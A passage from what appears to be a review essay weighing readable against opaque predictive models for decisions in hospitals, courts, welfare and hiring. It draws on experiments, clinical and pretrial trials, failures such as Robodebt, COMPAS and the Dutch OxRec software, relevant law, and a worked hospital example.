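| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is information overload, since people looking at a display of weights may not notice that an apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People who could see the weights correctly guessed that the model would predict a very high price, and then based their own estimates on that figure. People with a black box tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed it would predict a lower price and started from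 there.

The fourth experiment helps separate these explanations. It had no guessing step, which removed that source of anchoring, yet people who saw the weights still did worse. A red message pointing out the unusual layout then brought them level with the others, which suggests that overload was at least part of the problem. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights also did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices.

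The researchers recommend flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until someone asks to see them. A nurse who fills in NEWS2 by hand has to look at every reading, which may prevent this kind of oversight. However, nobody in these experiments had to calculate a score.

The experiments have several limitations. The participants were laypeople paid a few dollars at most, and they worked on one type of problem. The black box was a simple weighted sum with its weights hidden, so the results don't show whether people would catch the errors of a model made of hundreds of trees. The two-input model may also have looked crude to people who could see six other facts it didn't use.

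### Checking one case and auditing the whole model

The participants were checking one case at a time, whereas an auditor has to decide whether a rule is sensible for everyone it covers. Visible weights are much more useful for the auditor's task. In the apartment model, one bathroom adds as much to the predicted price as 350 square feet of floor area. The fourth experiment included an invented 350-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $1,050,000 to its predicted price for the bathrooms and $350,000 for the floor area. An auditor could tell from the weights alone that the model would misprice such apartments.

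Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their unusual apartments by reading the model's weights and working out where it would fail. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. So the visible formula hindered the people judging individual apartments but helped the researchers examining the model. However, the evidence that it helps auditors is only an anecdote from researchers reading a short formula they had fitted themselves.

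The experiments and trials described here studied people who use a model's output to decide individual cases. Helping these people is only one reason for wanting a readable model. None of the studies tested whether auditors find more faults in a clear model than in an opaque one. A proper test would plant the same faults in both and count how many the auditors found in each. The studies also didn't test whether defendants or patients can use a published score to find a mistake in their own files.

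### Why people avoid formulas

People also have to be willing to use a formula. The psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people often abandon a formula after seeing it make a mistake, even though they make mistakes themselves. They also found that people accept a formula more readily if they can adjust its predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the two badly priced apartments last so that seeing those errors wouldn't affect how people treated the model earlier.

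Resistance to formulas may fade with experience. In the third apartment experiment, the researchers told one group that a human expert had made the predictions. That group followed the predictions about as closely as people who knew that a model had made them.

Employers and admissions offices seldom use formulas, despite the evidence in their favor. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) collect the explanations in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*. Many practitioners don't know the evidence or don't realize that their own decisions are poor. Some feel that a formula takes away their autonomy and the discussion of candidates that they value. Others want to be able to tell a story about how they reached a decision. A readable formula may help them do that, but it won't give managers more autonomy.

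Meijer and colleagues describe compromises that let people keep some influence over the decision. One is to score the interviewer's overall impression and add that score to the formula. In their example, two applicants have totals of 13.5 and 13 on four measures, each scored out of 5. The interviewer gives the first applicant 2 for overall impression and the second 3.5, which brings their totals to 15.5 and 16.5 and reverses their order. A third applicant, who had 17 points, still ranks first despite an impression score of 2.5. According to Meijer and colleagues, this method is generally no more accurate than the plain formula, and it is less accurate only if the impression gets a large weight.

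Another compromise lets the interviewer see the total and then change it freely. Meijer and colleagues expect people to like this better but predict less well with it. It is also harder to audit than using the impression as one of the inputs, which lets an outsider see exactly how much the impression counted and which applicants it moved up or down. An employer with many applicants could also use the formula to draw up a shortlist and then choose from it by judgment. This limits the damage from a poor choice because most people on the list should be good.

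### When a person and a model do worse together

Letting people adjust a model's predictions makes them more willing to use it, but the adjustments may make the predictions less accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and people with the system's help. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, the person saw the system's output and made the final decision.

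To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

$$g = \frac{\text{average result of one method} - \text{average result of the other}}{\text{standard deviation of the results}}.$$

A g of 0.5 means that the first method did better by half a standard deviation.

| Person and AI together, compared with | g |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
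| The AI alone, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |
| The person alone, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |

People did better with AI than without it, but when the AI outperformed people, it did better alone than with them. In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

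People must have been wrong in more than half of the hotel reviews where they disagreed with the AI, by Grove and Meehl's arithmetic. An institution that lets its experts freely override a formula should therefore expect to lose accuracy where the formula is better than the experts, as it often is in hiring. It may gain accuracy where the experts are better, as in some medical diagnoses. It can't know which applies until it has measured the accuracy of the formula and the experts separately.

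The comparison with "whichever did better" is slightly harsh, because the better one may have been partly lucky in that experiment. The results also varied widely, and many participants were online workers rather than professionals. Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference, which is another reason to doubt that a readable model will by itself improve decisions about individual cases.

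A follow-up, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers experiments with generative AI and leaves out simple predictive models. AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers. In 171 comparisons, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future experiments, because studies that provided explanations may have differed in other ways. They also found better results when people and AI did separate parts of a task, which gives some support for having experts code the inputs and a formula add them up.

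### Doctors with diagnostic rules

Trials in hospitals and clinics show what happens when professionals use simple rules on real patients. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care*, collected 27 randomized trials that compared care with and without a diagnostic prediction rule. These are the most relevant results:

| Suspected problem | Trials | Effect of using a rule |
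|---|---|---|
| Bacterial throat infection | 5 | 14% fewer antibiotic prescriptions |
| Heart attack or similar | 3 | More early discharges, fewer admissions or fewer heart tests, depending on the trial |
| Pneumonia | 3 | Fewer antibiotics, with no worse outcomes |
| Appendicitis | 5 | No clear reduction in unnecessary operations |
| Serious infection in feverish children | 3 | No improvement |
| Broken neck | 1 | Fewer scans or x-rays, with no missed injuries |
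| Brain injury | 1 | No fewer scans |

The most common benefit was that patients had fewer tests and treatments. Only 3 of the 27 trials measured patients' health as the main outcome. In one of these, patients whose doctors used a sore throat score typically recovered from the worse symptoms in four days instead of five. Doctors in the comparison group had a policy of delaying antibiotics, so the gain might be different where doctors prescribe them at once.

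Sanders and colleagues judged 20 of the trials to have a high or unclear risk of bias on at least three of six criteria. The three chest pain trials had a lower risk of bias. In one, 57% of patients had further heart tests within 30 days when doctors used the HEART score with repeated blood tests, compared with 69% under usual care. In another, fewer patients were admitted to hospital, with no difference in deaths or heart attacks after a year. Doctors in these trials used each score together with blood tests or other new steps, so the results can't be attributed to the scores alone.

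Doctors could overrule most of the rules, and two trials show roughly how much this mattered. In one, a score built from three laboratory tests was meant to reduce antibiotic use in children with fever. About 42% of children got antibiotics whether or not their doctors had the score. If the doctors had always followed it, the figure would have been 31%. The score had no effect on prescribing because doctors didn't follow it, though these percentages don't show whether the extra prescriptions were needed.

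In the HEART trial, doctors ordered further tests for 19 of the 66 patients whom the pathway classed as low risk. None of the 19 had a major heart problem during follow-up. The tests look unnecessary in hindsight, although 19 patients are too few to rule out a risk of such problems as high as about 15%. If the doctors had followed the pathway, 53% of patients would have gone home early instead of 40%.

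Following a rule can also do harm. In the French trial of the Ottawa ankle rules, three patients who weren't x-rayed turned out to have fractures, and all three were in the group whose doctors used the rules. The researchers didn't actively follow patients up, so they may have missed other fractures.

These trials are good evidence that a short rule can change medical decisions, sometimes for the better. They compared rules with ordinary care, so they can't show whether doctors would have done better or worse with an opaque model.

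### Judges with a published risk score

Dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published points score based on a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It rates the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A local formula then turns these scores into a recommendation on bail. The printout lists the inputs as well as the result, so a lawyer can check them.

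*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomized trial of a pretrial risk score in real court hearings, in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and court staff gave the official deciding on bail a printout of the score only if the number was even. The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

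*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The score changed decisions modestly. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, officials released 45% without cash bail when they had the printout and 58% when they didn't. But across everyone in the trial, 28% of people whose officials had the printout were accused of a new offense before their case ended, compared with 27% of the others. The researchers also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

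Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the PSA may not have separated high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. A more accurate model might have helped with that. Second, bail itself may have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released without cash bail but not if they had to pay. If that is right, even a perfect prediction of risk could have prevented few crimes or missed court dates.

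*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general weakness of risk scores. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of committing a crime if released without bail. Cash bail would cut one person's risk to 10% and leave the other's at 30%. A risk score gives both the same number, although bail is useful in only one case. The paper proposes estimating how each possible decision would change the outcome. This is as difficult for boosted trees as for a points score, because nobody sees what would have happened under the decisions that weren't made.

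They illustrate the idea with a second trial, of 9,855 cases in Utah, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. The judges were far harsher than the PSA system's recommendations. When the system recommended release without cash bail, judges without the printout agreed in about 20% of cases and judges with it in about 28%. Imai and colleagues caution that these raw figures can't show whether the judges or the recommendations were right.

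In Dane County, the overrides seem to have been mostly sound. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses interim data to compare the official alone, the official with the PSA, and the PSA recommendation alone. With the printout, the official agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases, up from 70%, but made wrong decisions at the same rate. Following the recommendation automatically would have produced more wrong decisions about missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. The local formula that turns scores into recommendations may be partly at fault, since a cautious cut-off makes any scoring system look harsh.

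This result doesn't fully agree with the laboratory experiments, in which people who were better than the AI usually gained from its advice. It also conflicts with the estimates from New York that a model could greatly improve on judges' decisions. Those estimates were for a different model and different people, and nobody tried that model in court.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the wider evidence in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. In one laboratory study, people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing a model's advice. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found somewhat less imprisonment and reoffending where courts used risk scores, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Most scores in use come from older statistical methods rather than machine learning, so these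 findings are weak evidence of how judges would treat an opaque model.

The review also describes a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges who could overrule a score. Some of them made better decisions than the score would have. These judges were much less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this evidence suggestive because the study covered so few judges. It suggests that a court could improve on both a fixed score and unrestricted overrides by recording the reason for each override and learning which reasons are predictive.

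## The record of deployed systems

Few institutions run a trial like Dane County's before they put a model into use. Early warning scores are widely used in hospital wards, but a review cited in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* found only one trial that randomized individual patients. That trial found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. Most evidence about models in use therefore comes from accuracy tests on patient records, and from court cases and official inquiries after something went wrong.

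### Three ward scores on the same patients

In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, NEWS, a chart that nurses can add up by hand, had a slightly higher AUC than Epic's secret deterioration index but a clearly lower one than eCARTv5, which is also opaque. The order was the same at all seven hospital sites, which belong to the Yale New Haven system. The result favors neither simple nor opaque models outright.

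Hospital staff notice the difference mainly through alarms. The table below counts a patient as caught if the score reached the cut-off at any time before the patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care:

| Score and cut-off | Stays with an alarm | Deteriorating patients caught | Typical warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5, 94 | 20% | 84% | 22 hours |
| NEWS, 5 | 32% | 84% | 31 hours |
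| Epic's index, 41 | 33% | 82% | 31 hours |
| eCARTv5, 97 | 13% | 76% | 11 hours |
| NEWS, 7 | 14% | 67% | 8 hours |
| Epic's index, 54 | 10% | 54% | 1 hour |

At the lower cut-offs, NEWS caught 66 more patients than eCARTv5 but raised alarms for 41,540 more, or about 24 extra patients a day across the seven sites. At the higher cut-offs, eCARTv5 caught 1,473 more patients than NEWS and raised alarms for 4,809 fewer. A hospital that insists on the paper chart would use more of its nurses' time or miss more patients.

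Edelson and colleagues attribute eCARTv5's lead partly to its boosted trees, which can use interactions between inputs and handle missing readings, and partly to its extra inputs. Two of the most important are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours, which none of the other scores includes. A computerized points score could easily include both.

The finding against Epic's index is less secure. The index was running live in these hospitals, while the researchers calculated the other two scores from records afterwards. If a high Epic score led staff to treat a patient in time, the researchers would count that score as a false alarm. The results were similar whether or not a site sent alerts to nurses' phones, which is somewhat reassuring. But in two studies at other hospitals, Epic's index appeared to do better than NEWS. Several of the researchers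 had developed eCARTv5, so a comparison by outsiders would be better evidence of its lead. The researchers also couldn't measure whether staff learned anything new from any of the alarms.

### A secret weighted sum for sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis that Epic released in 2018. The first version was a logistic regression, one of the simpler types of model, but it was proprietary. Outside tests of that version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

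*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) suggests several reasons for the poor results, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model was partly predicting the doctor's own conclusion. Anyone with the list of inputs and their weights could have questioned that choice.

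Hospitals could also have found the weakness by comparing the scores with their own patients' outcomes, but they commonly adopt such tools without this check. University researchers reported in 2021, three years after the tool's release, that it performed poorly.

In its second version, from 2022, Epic replaced the weighted sum with a more complex boosted-tree model. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version was better in all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Not all of the improvement can be attributed to the trees, because Epic also fixed problems in its method and adjusts the new version to each hospital's past data. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* adds that Epic trained the new version on the same definition of sepsis that Wong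 and colleagues used to judge both versions.

Each hospital still needs to check the new version on its own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set its cut-off at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's cut-off, it would miss more cases than it expected. Even with the right cut-offs, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

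Wong and colleagues found these problems without inspecting the model's internals, which supports the argument that outsiders can judge an opaque model by its results. But such testing helps only if someone does it and hospitals act on the findings. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original version of the model.

### A wrong answer on a prison form

Measuring a system's overall accuracy doesn't reveal a mistake in one person's file. COMPAS predicted rearrest in Broward County about as well as any simple formula, but it could still give a particular prisoner a badly wrong score.

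Glenn Rodríguez went to prison in New York State at 16 for his part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. By 2016 he had served about 26 years, the last ten without a disciplinary infraction. The parole board turned him down that July, partly because of a high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, according to a 2017 Washington Monthly article by a lawyer he had written to.

The staff member who filled in Rodríguez's form had answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the person appears "to have notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez could see the answer but not how much it counted, because the company kept the weights secret. He worked that out by comparing forms with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his on everything except question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale when staff reassessed him and changed only that answer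 from "yes" to "no".

COMPAS already had a separate entry for a prisoner's official disciplinary record, so question 19 added only the evaluator's opinion. Rodríguez found that some men with recent violence on their records had received a "no" on that question and a low score. If the company had published the weights, a reader could have noticed that a single opinion was enough to move someone from the bottom of the scale almost to the top.

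The prison could have found the mistake by checking the answer against his record. Rodríguez found it himself, and by September 2016 he had persuaded the prison's rehabilitation coordinator to agree in writing that the answer should change. Nobody changed it, so he went before the board again in January 2017 with the same score. The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) reports that he won parole anyway and left in mid-May, about ten months after the refusal.

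With a published formula, he could have calculated the effect of the error as soon as he saw the form, without relying on other prisoners' papers. He might also have persuaded the board to discount the score. But the formula wouldn't have made the prison redo the assessment, since the prison had already accepted that the answer was wrong.

### Teacher scores that nobody could verify

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly by a score that the software company SAS calculated from students' test results. The method compared the progress of a teacher's students with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error. A score below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. Teachers with scores of −2.01 and −1.99 therefore got different ratings, although the difference between their scores was meaningless.

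The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas reports that student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal for several years, and that the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its software as a trade secret, even from the district, which neither checked the scores nor hired anyone to check them. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher did and still couldn't reproduce the scores.

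Even without the secrecy, a teacher would have needed test data from across the state to verify a score, because each score depended on the results of other teachers' students. The district said it couldn't correct one teacher's data without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's score. A much simpler formula would have the same problem if it compared each teacher with everyone else.

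The judge compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested because the laboratory no longer had them. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. By the same reasoning, the Houston judge let the teachers proceed with their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. The judge rejected their claim that the scores were irrational, since the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' own experts had agreed that good evidence linked the scores to teachers' effect on test results.

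*Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district and the union settled in October 2017, six years after the district adopted the scores. According to the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't independently test or challenge.

The case didn't establish that any particular score was wrong. SAS could have looked for errors, and the district could have paid for an audit, but the teachers who stood to lose their jobs had no way to do either. As a result, nobody knows how many mistakes there were.

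### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, began in 2015 and relied on a calculation that anyone could follow. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each two-week period, but the tax office held only longer-term totals. In its simplest form, the scheme assumed that

$$\text{income in each fortnight} = \frac{\text{income for the tax year}}{26}.$$

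Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then studies for the other half, earning nothing and claiming a benefit. The student's income for the year is $26,000, so the formula assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $300 a fortnight, the student appears to have received $350 too much in each of those 13 fortnights. The government would demand $4,550 from the student, who had reported everything correctly and owed nothing.

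Robodebt's averaging formula gives the right answer for people whose earnings never change. In The Conversation, an expert who reported to the public inquiry into the scheme writes that it is unlikely to work for people without standard full-time hours. Errors are especially likely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme's use of averaging neither gave accurate results nor followed the rules for calculating income. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people.

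Anyone with a year of payslips could find the fault, and many people did. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that the averaging was unlawful. He told The Canberra Times that it was "a simple issue". The government still kept raising debts solely from averages until November 2019. A federal court found the scheme unlawful that year.

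Robodebt is strong evidence that a readable rule doesn't by itself protect people from harm. The arithmetic was clear enough for critics to explain the error almost immediately, but they couldn't make the government stop the scheme. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored questions and advice about whether it was legal.

This case is weaker evidence in favor of complex models. A neural network couldn't have determined which fortnights a student had worked from the yearly total either. Collecting the payslips before claiming a debt would have solved the problem and made prediction unnecessary.

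The scheme was also less open than its simple arithmetic suggests. The royal commission's *Report* (2023) recommends that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, explain them in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. It also proposes a body to audit such systems and a way to publish important early tribunal rulings like Carney's. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

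### A published formula and faulty software

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges on how to reduce the risk that someone will reoffend. Since 2018 it has used OxRec, a formula from Oxford University that uses 13 facts about a person to estimate their chance of reoffending within two years. The developers published the formula with all its weights. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a January 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), found that the probation service's software had never calculated the formula correctly.

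The inspectors found three faults in the code:

- The software used the formula for prisoners on people who had not been in prison, and the other way round.
- It counted anyone detained for less than six months as never detained. (Because of the swap, these people happened to get the right formula.)
- It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 in predicting reoffending of any kind.

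They then ran all the possible combinations of inputs through the software's version and through the intended one, and compared the risk categories:

| Category from the software | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These figures also include the effect of other departures from the original method. For example, the probation service treated everyone as having no severe mental illness, which made the estimated risk too low for people who had one. The figures describe combinations of inputs, so the share of real people in the wrong category may have been different. The inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mentioned OxRec but didn't study how much the errors changed anyone's advice or sentence.

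OxRec would have had weaknesses even if its software had been free of errors. Its developers had fitted it to Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the probation service used it on Dutch suspects and convicted people in general. The Dutch version defined 11 of the 13 inputs differently. For example, it counted volunteering and caring for children as having a job, while the Swedish version counted only paid work. The AUC was 0.75 in the Swedish data and 0.68 in a Dutch test. After that test, the developers lowered everyone's predicted risk to fit Dutch reoffending rates but kept the Swedish weights.

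The predicted chance was wrong in every case, so recalculating a single one by hand could have revealed the problem. The probation service had everything it needed to do this. A defense lawyer with the client's 13 answers could have done it too, because the service's reports to the court gave the predicted percentage. But nobody found the faults until the inspectorate investigated in 2025, seven years after the software went into use. The inspectorate told the service's directors that July. By February 2026 the service had paused OxRec, and the Dutch justice ministry planned to bring it back once the service had made all the improvements.

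Publication did attract some scrutiny. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling. The inspectorate agrees that using two of the inputs, income and a neighborhood score, could lead to discrimination against people with a migration background. People read the formula and argued about its contents, but apparently assumed that the software applied it correctly.

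The same inspection found no errors in how the software calculated three points scores for men suspected or convicted of sexual offenses. Each answer in these scores adds a whole number of points, which staff can see, whereas OxRec's software hid the weights from its users. Three scores are too few to prove that visible points prevent software errors, but a probation officer who sees the points can at least check the sum. However, two of the three scores had never been tested in the Netherlands, and the software left out the combined score that their manuals require when staff use more than one.

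### Why the cases can't be counted

These cases show that a secret formula can hide a wrong input, and that a readable one can be unlawful or be run incorrectly for years. They can't show how often these failures happen, because such cases become public only after somebody finds a fault, and nobody has counted the comparable systems that worked.

A count of known failures could mislead because outsiders may discover faults more often in one kind of system than in the other. Suppose there are 100 readable systems and 100 opaque ones, and 20 of each have a serious fault. If outsiders discover half of the faults in the readable systems and a fifth of those in the opaque ones, the public record will contain 10 readable failures and 4 opaque ones. Readable systems will look more than twice as dangerous, although both kinds are equally faulty. Opaque systems could instead look worse if journalists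 and lawyers are more interested in secret algorithms.

To estimate how often systems fail, inspectors would have to pick a random sample of them and test each one. The Dutch inspection was a small step in this direction, because the inspectors didn't wait for a complaint but listed seven algorithms that the probation service used and examined all four that predicted reoffending. They found coding errors in one of the four, but four tools in one organization can't give a reliable failure rate for systems in general.

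### What the law requires

The main US and EU laws and rulings on high-stakes decisions don't require a simple model. They differ in how much explanation a person can demand.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court gave defendants very little help in challenging secret risk scores. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, rated him high risk, and he was sentenced to six years in prison. He argued that he couldn't challenge the score without knowing how the company calculated it. The court held that a judge may consider such a score as long as it doesn't determine the sentence, and it let the company keep the method secret (Chan, 2024). The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017.

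The Wisconsin court did require written warnings alongside the score, including one that the company does not disclose how it calculates the score. It also reasoned that Loomis could check his own answers on the questionnaire. That may help little, since Rodríguez found the wrong answer on his form but couldn't tell from the form how much it mattered.

The Houston opinion goes further, because it would let people test the score that led to their dismissal. That requires an auditable model, but not necessarily a simple one. Other courts don't have to follow the opinion, because it came from a single trial-level judge before any trial, and the parties then settled. The judge also didn't order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a secret score prevents a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone.

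Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. This duty remains in force in late 2026 and has no exception for complex models. The lender can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. A lender can therefore use boosted trees and take its reasons from a post-hoc method such as SHAP, even though such methods only estimate what the model did. The applicant can use the reasons to ask about the decision but can't recalculate it from them.

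The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her personal data to reach the result.

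In the court's view, handing over a complex formula would not meet that standard, because most people couldn't understand it. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the outcome (a counterfactual explanation). A company that says the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A lender can satisfy this ruling while using an opaque model.

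The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organization uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects someone. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and the right applies even if a person took part in the decision. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set the start date as August 2, 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone the main rules that define and govern high-risk systems to December 2027, but not the article on explanations, so it is unclear how much people can use the right before then.

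Organizations that use high-risk systems face duties including documentation, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, but none of these rules out an opaque model. The Dutch inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk system and expects most of these duties to apply to it from August 2, 2030, because a public body was already using it. The probation service had argued that OxRec wasn't AI because it doesn't keep learning.

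The inspectorate interprets the Act as excluding the three points scores for sexual offenses, because people wrote their rules by hand and no computer derived them from data. A court could therefore receive two risk scores for the same man, both short enough to check on paper, with the Act's protections applying to only one.

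## A worked choice between a simple and an opaque model

A hospital choosing between two ward scores can do much of the comparison on paper. This example is invented, but a lender or welfare agency could follow the same steps with its own figures.

Suppose 10,000 patients pass through the wards in a year and 500 of them deteriorate. Staff have time to answer 2,000 alarms, so the cut-offs for a simple points score and an opaque model are each set to produce that number. The simple score catches 350 of the 500 patients and gives 1,650 false alarms. The opaque model catches 365 and gives 1,635 false alarms. The opaque model is slightly better on both counts, as such models often are on tabular data.

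### The break-even calculation

Either model can develop a hidden fault. For instance, a software update might make it read yesterday's blood pressure instead of today's. Suppose such a fault reduces either model's catches by 60 a year for as long as it lasts.

Let G be the opaque model's yearly gain in catches, H the yearly loss from a fault, and $s_o$ and $s_s$ the shares of time that the opaque and simple models spend with an undetected fault. The opaque model catches more patients in the long run if

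$$G > H\,(s_o - s_s).$$

Here G/H is 15/60, or 0.25. The opaque model's gain disappears if it has an undetected fault for 25 percentage points more of the time than the simple score. For example, if the simple score is faulty 10% of the time and the opaque model 35%, both catch 344 patients a year on average.

These shares depend on how often faults arise and how quickly staff find and repair them. If a model runs properly for an average of two years before a fault appears, and staff then take d years to find and repair it, the model is faulty for a share d/(2 + d) of the time. Suppose staff take three months for the simple score, which makes it faulty 11% of the time. If they take 18 months for the opaque model, it is faulty 43% of the time, a difference of 32 points, and the simple score is the better choice. If they take only six months, the opaque model is faulty 20% of the time, a difference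 of 9 points, and it is the better choice. The two models are equally good when staff take about 14 months for the opaque one.

The table varies the gain and the harm. A plus sign means that the opaque model catches more patients a year.

| Gain | Harm of a fault | Break-even difference | Opaque faults last 18 months | Opaque faults last 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 | 25 points | −4.0 | +9.7 |
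| 5 | 60 | 8 points | −14.0 | −0.3 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 points | +11.0 | +24.7 |
| 15 | 30 | 50 points | +5.5 | +12.3 |
| 15 | 200 | 7.5 points | −48.5 | −2.8 |

Six months is a realistic target, because a hospital can find a fault in an opaque model without understanding the model. In a normal quarter, about 125 patients deteriorate and the opaque model catches about 91 of them. With the fault, it would catch about 76. Chance typically moves the quarterly count by about 5, so anyone who checked would notice a drop of 15. A fault that made the model miss 10 more patients a year could stay hidden for years. It would do less harm overall, but all of it might fall on one small group, such as patients on dialysis.

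The three-month figure for the simple score is harder to defend. Dutch probation staff ran a published formula incorrectly for seven years, and people in experiments often missed mistakes made by a formula they could see. If nobody checks either model, both are faulty for the same share of the time and the opaque model keeps its full gain of 15 patients. But a model with 97 inputs can go wrong in more places than one with seven. If the opaque model ran properly for only one year between faults, it would be faulty 33% of the time even if each fault lasted only six months, and its lead would shrink to fewer than 2 patients.

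### Weighing misses against false alarms

Fixing the number of alarms made the comparison easy. Often one model catches more patients but also raises more false alarms, so the hospital has to decide how many extra false alarms it would accept to catch one more patient. The standard method for comparing models in this situation is decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and lists this type of analysis among the few that are essential to report.

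The method calculates a model's net benefit,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{n} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n}\times\frac{p}{1-p},$$

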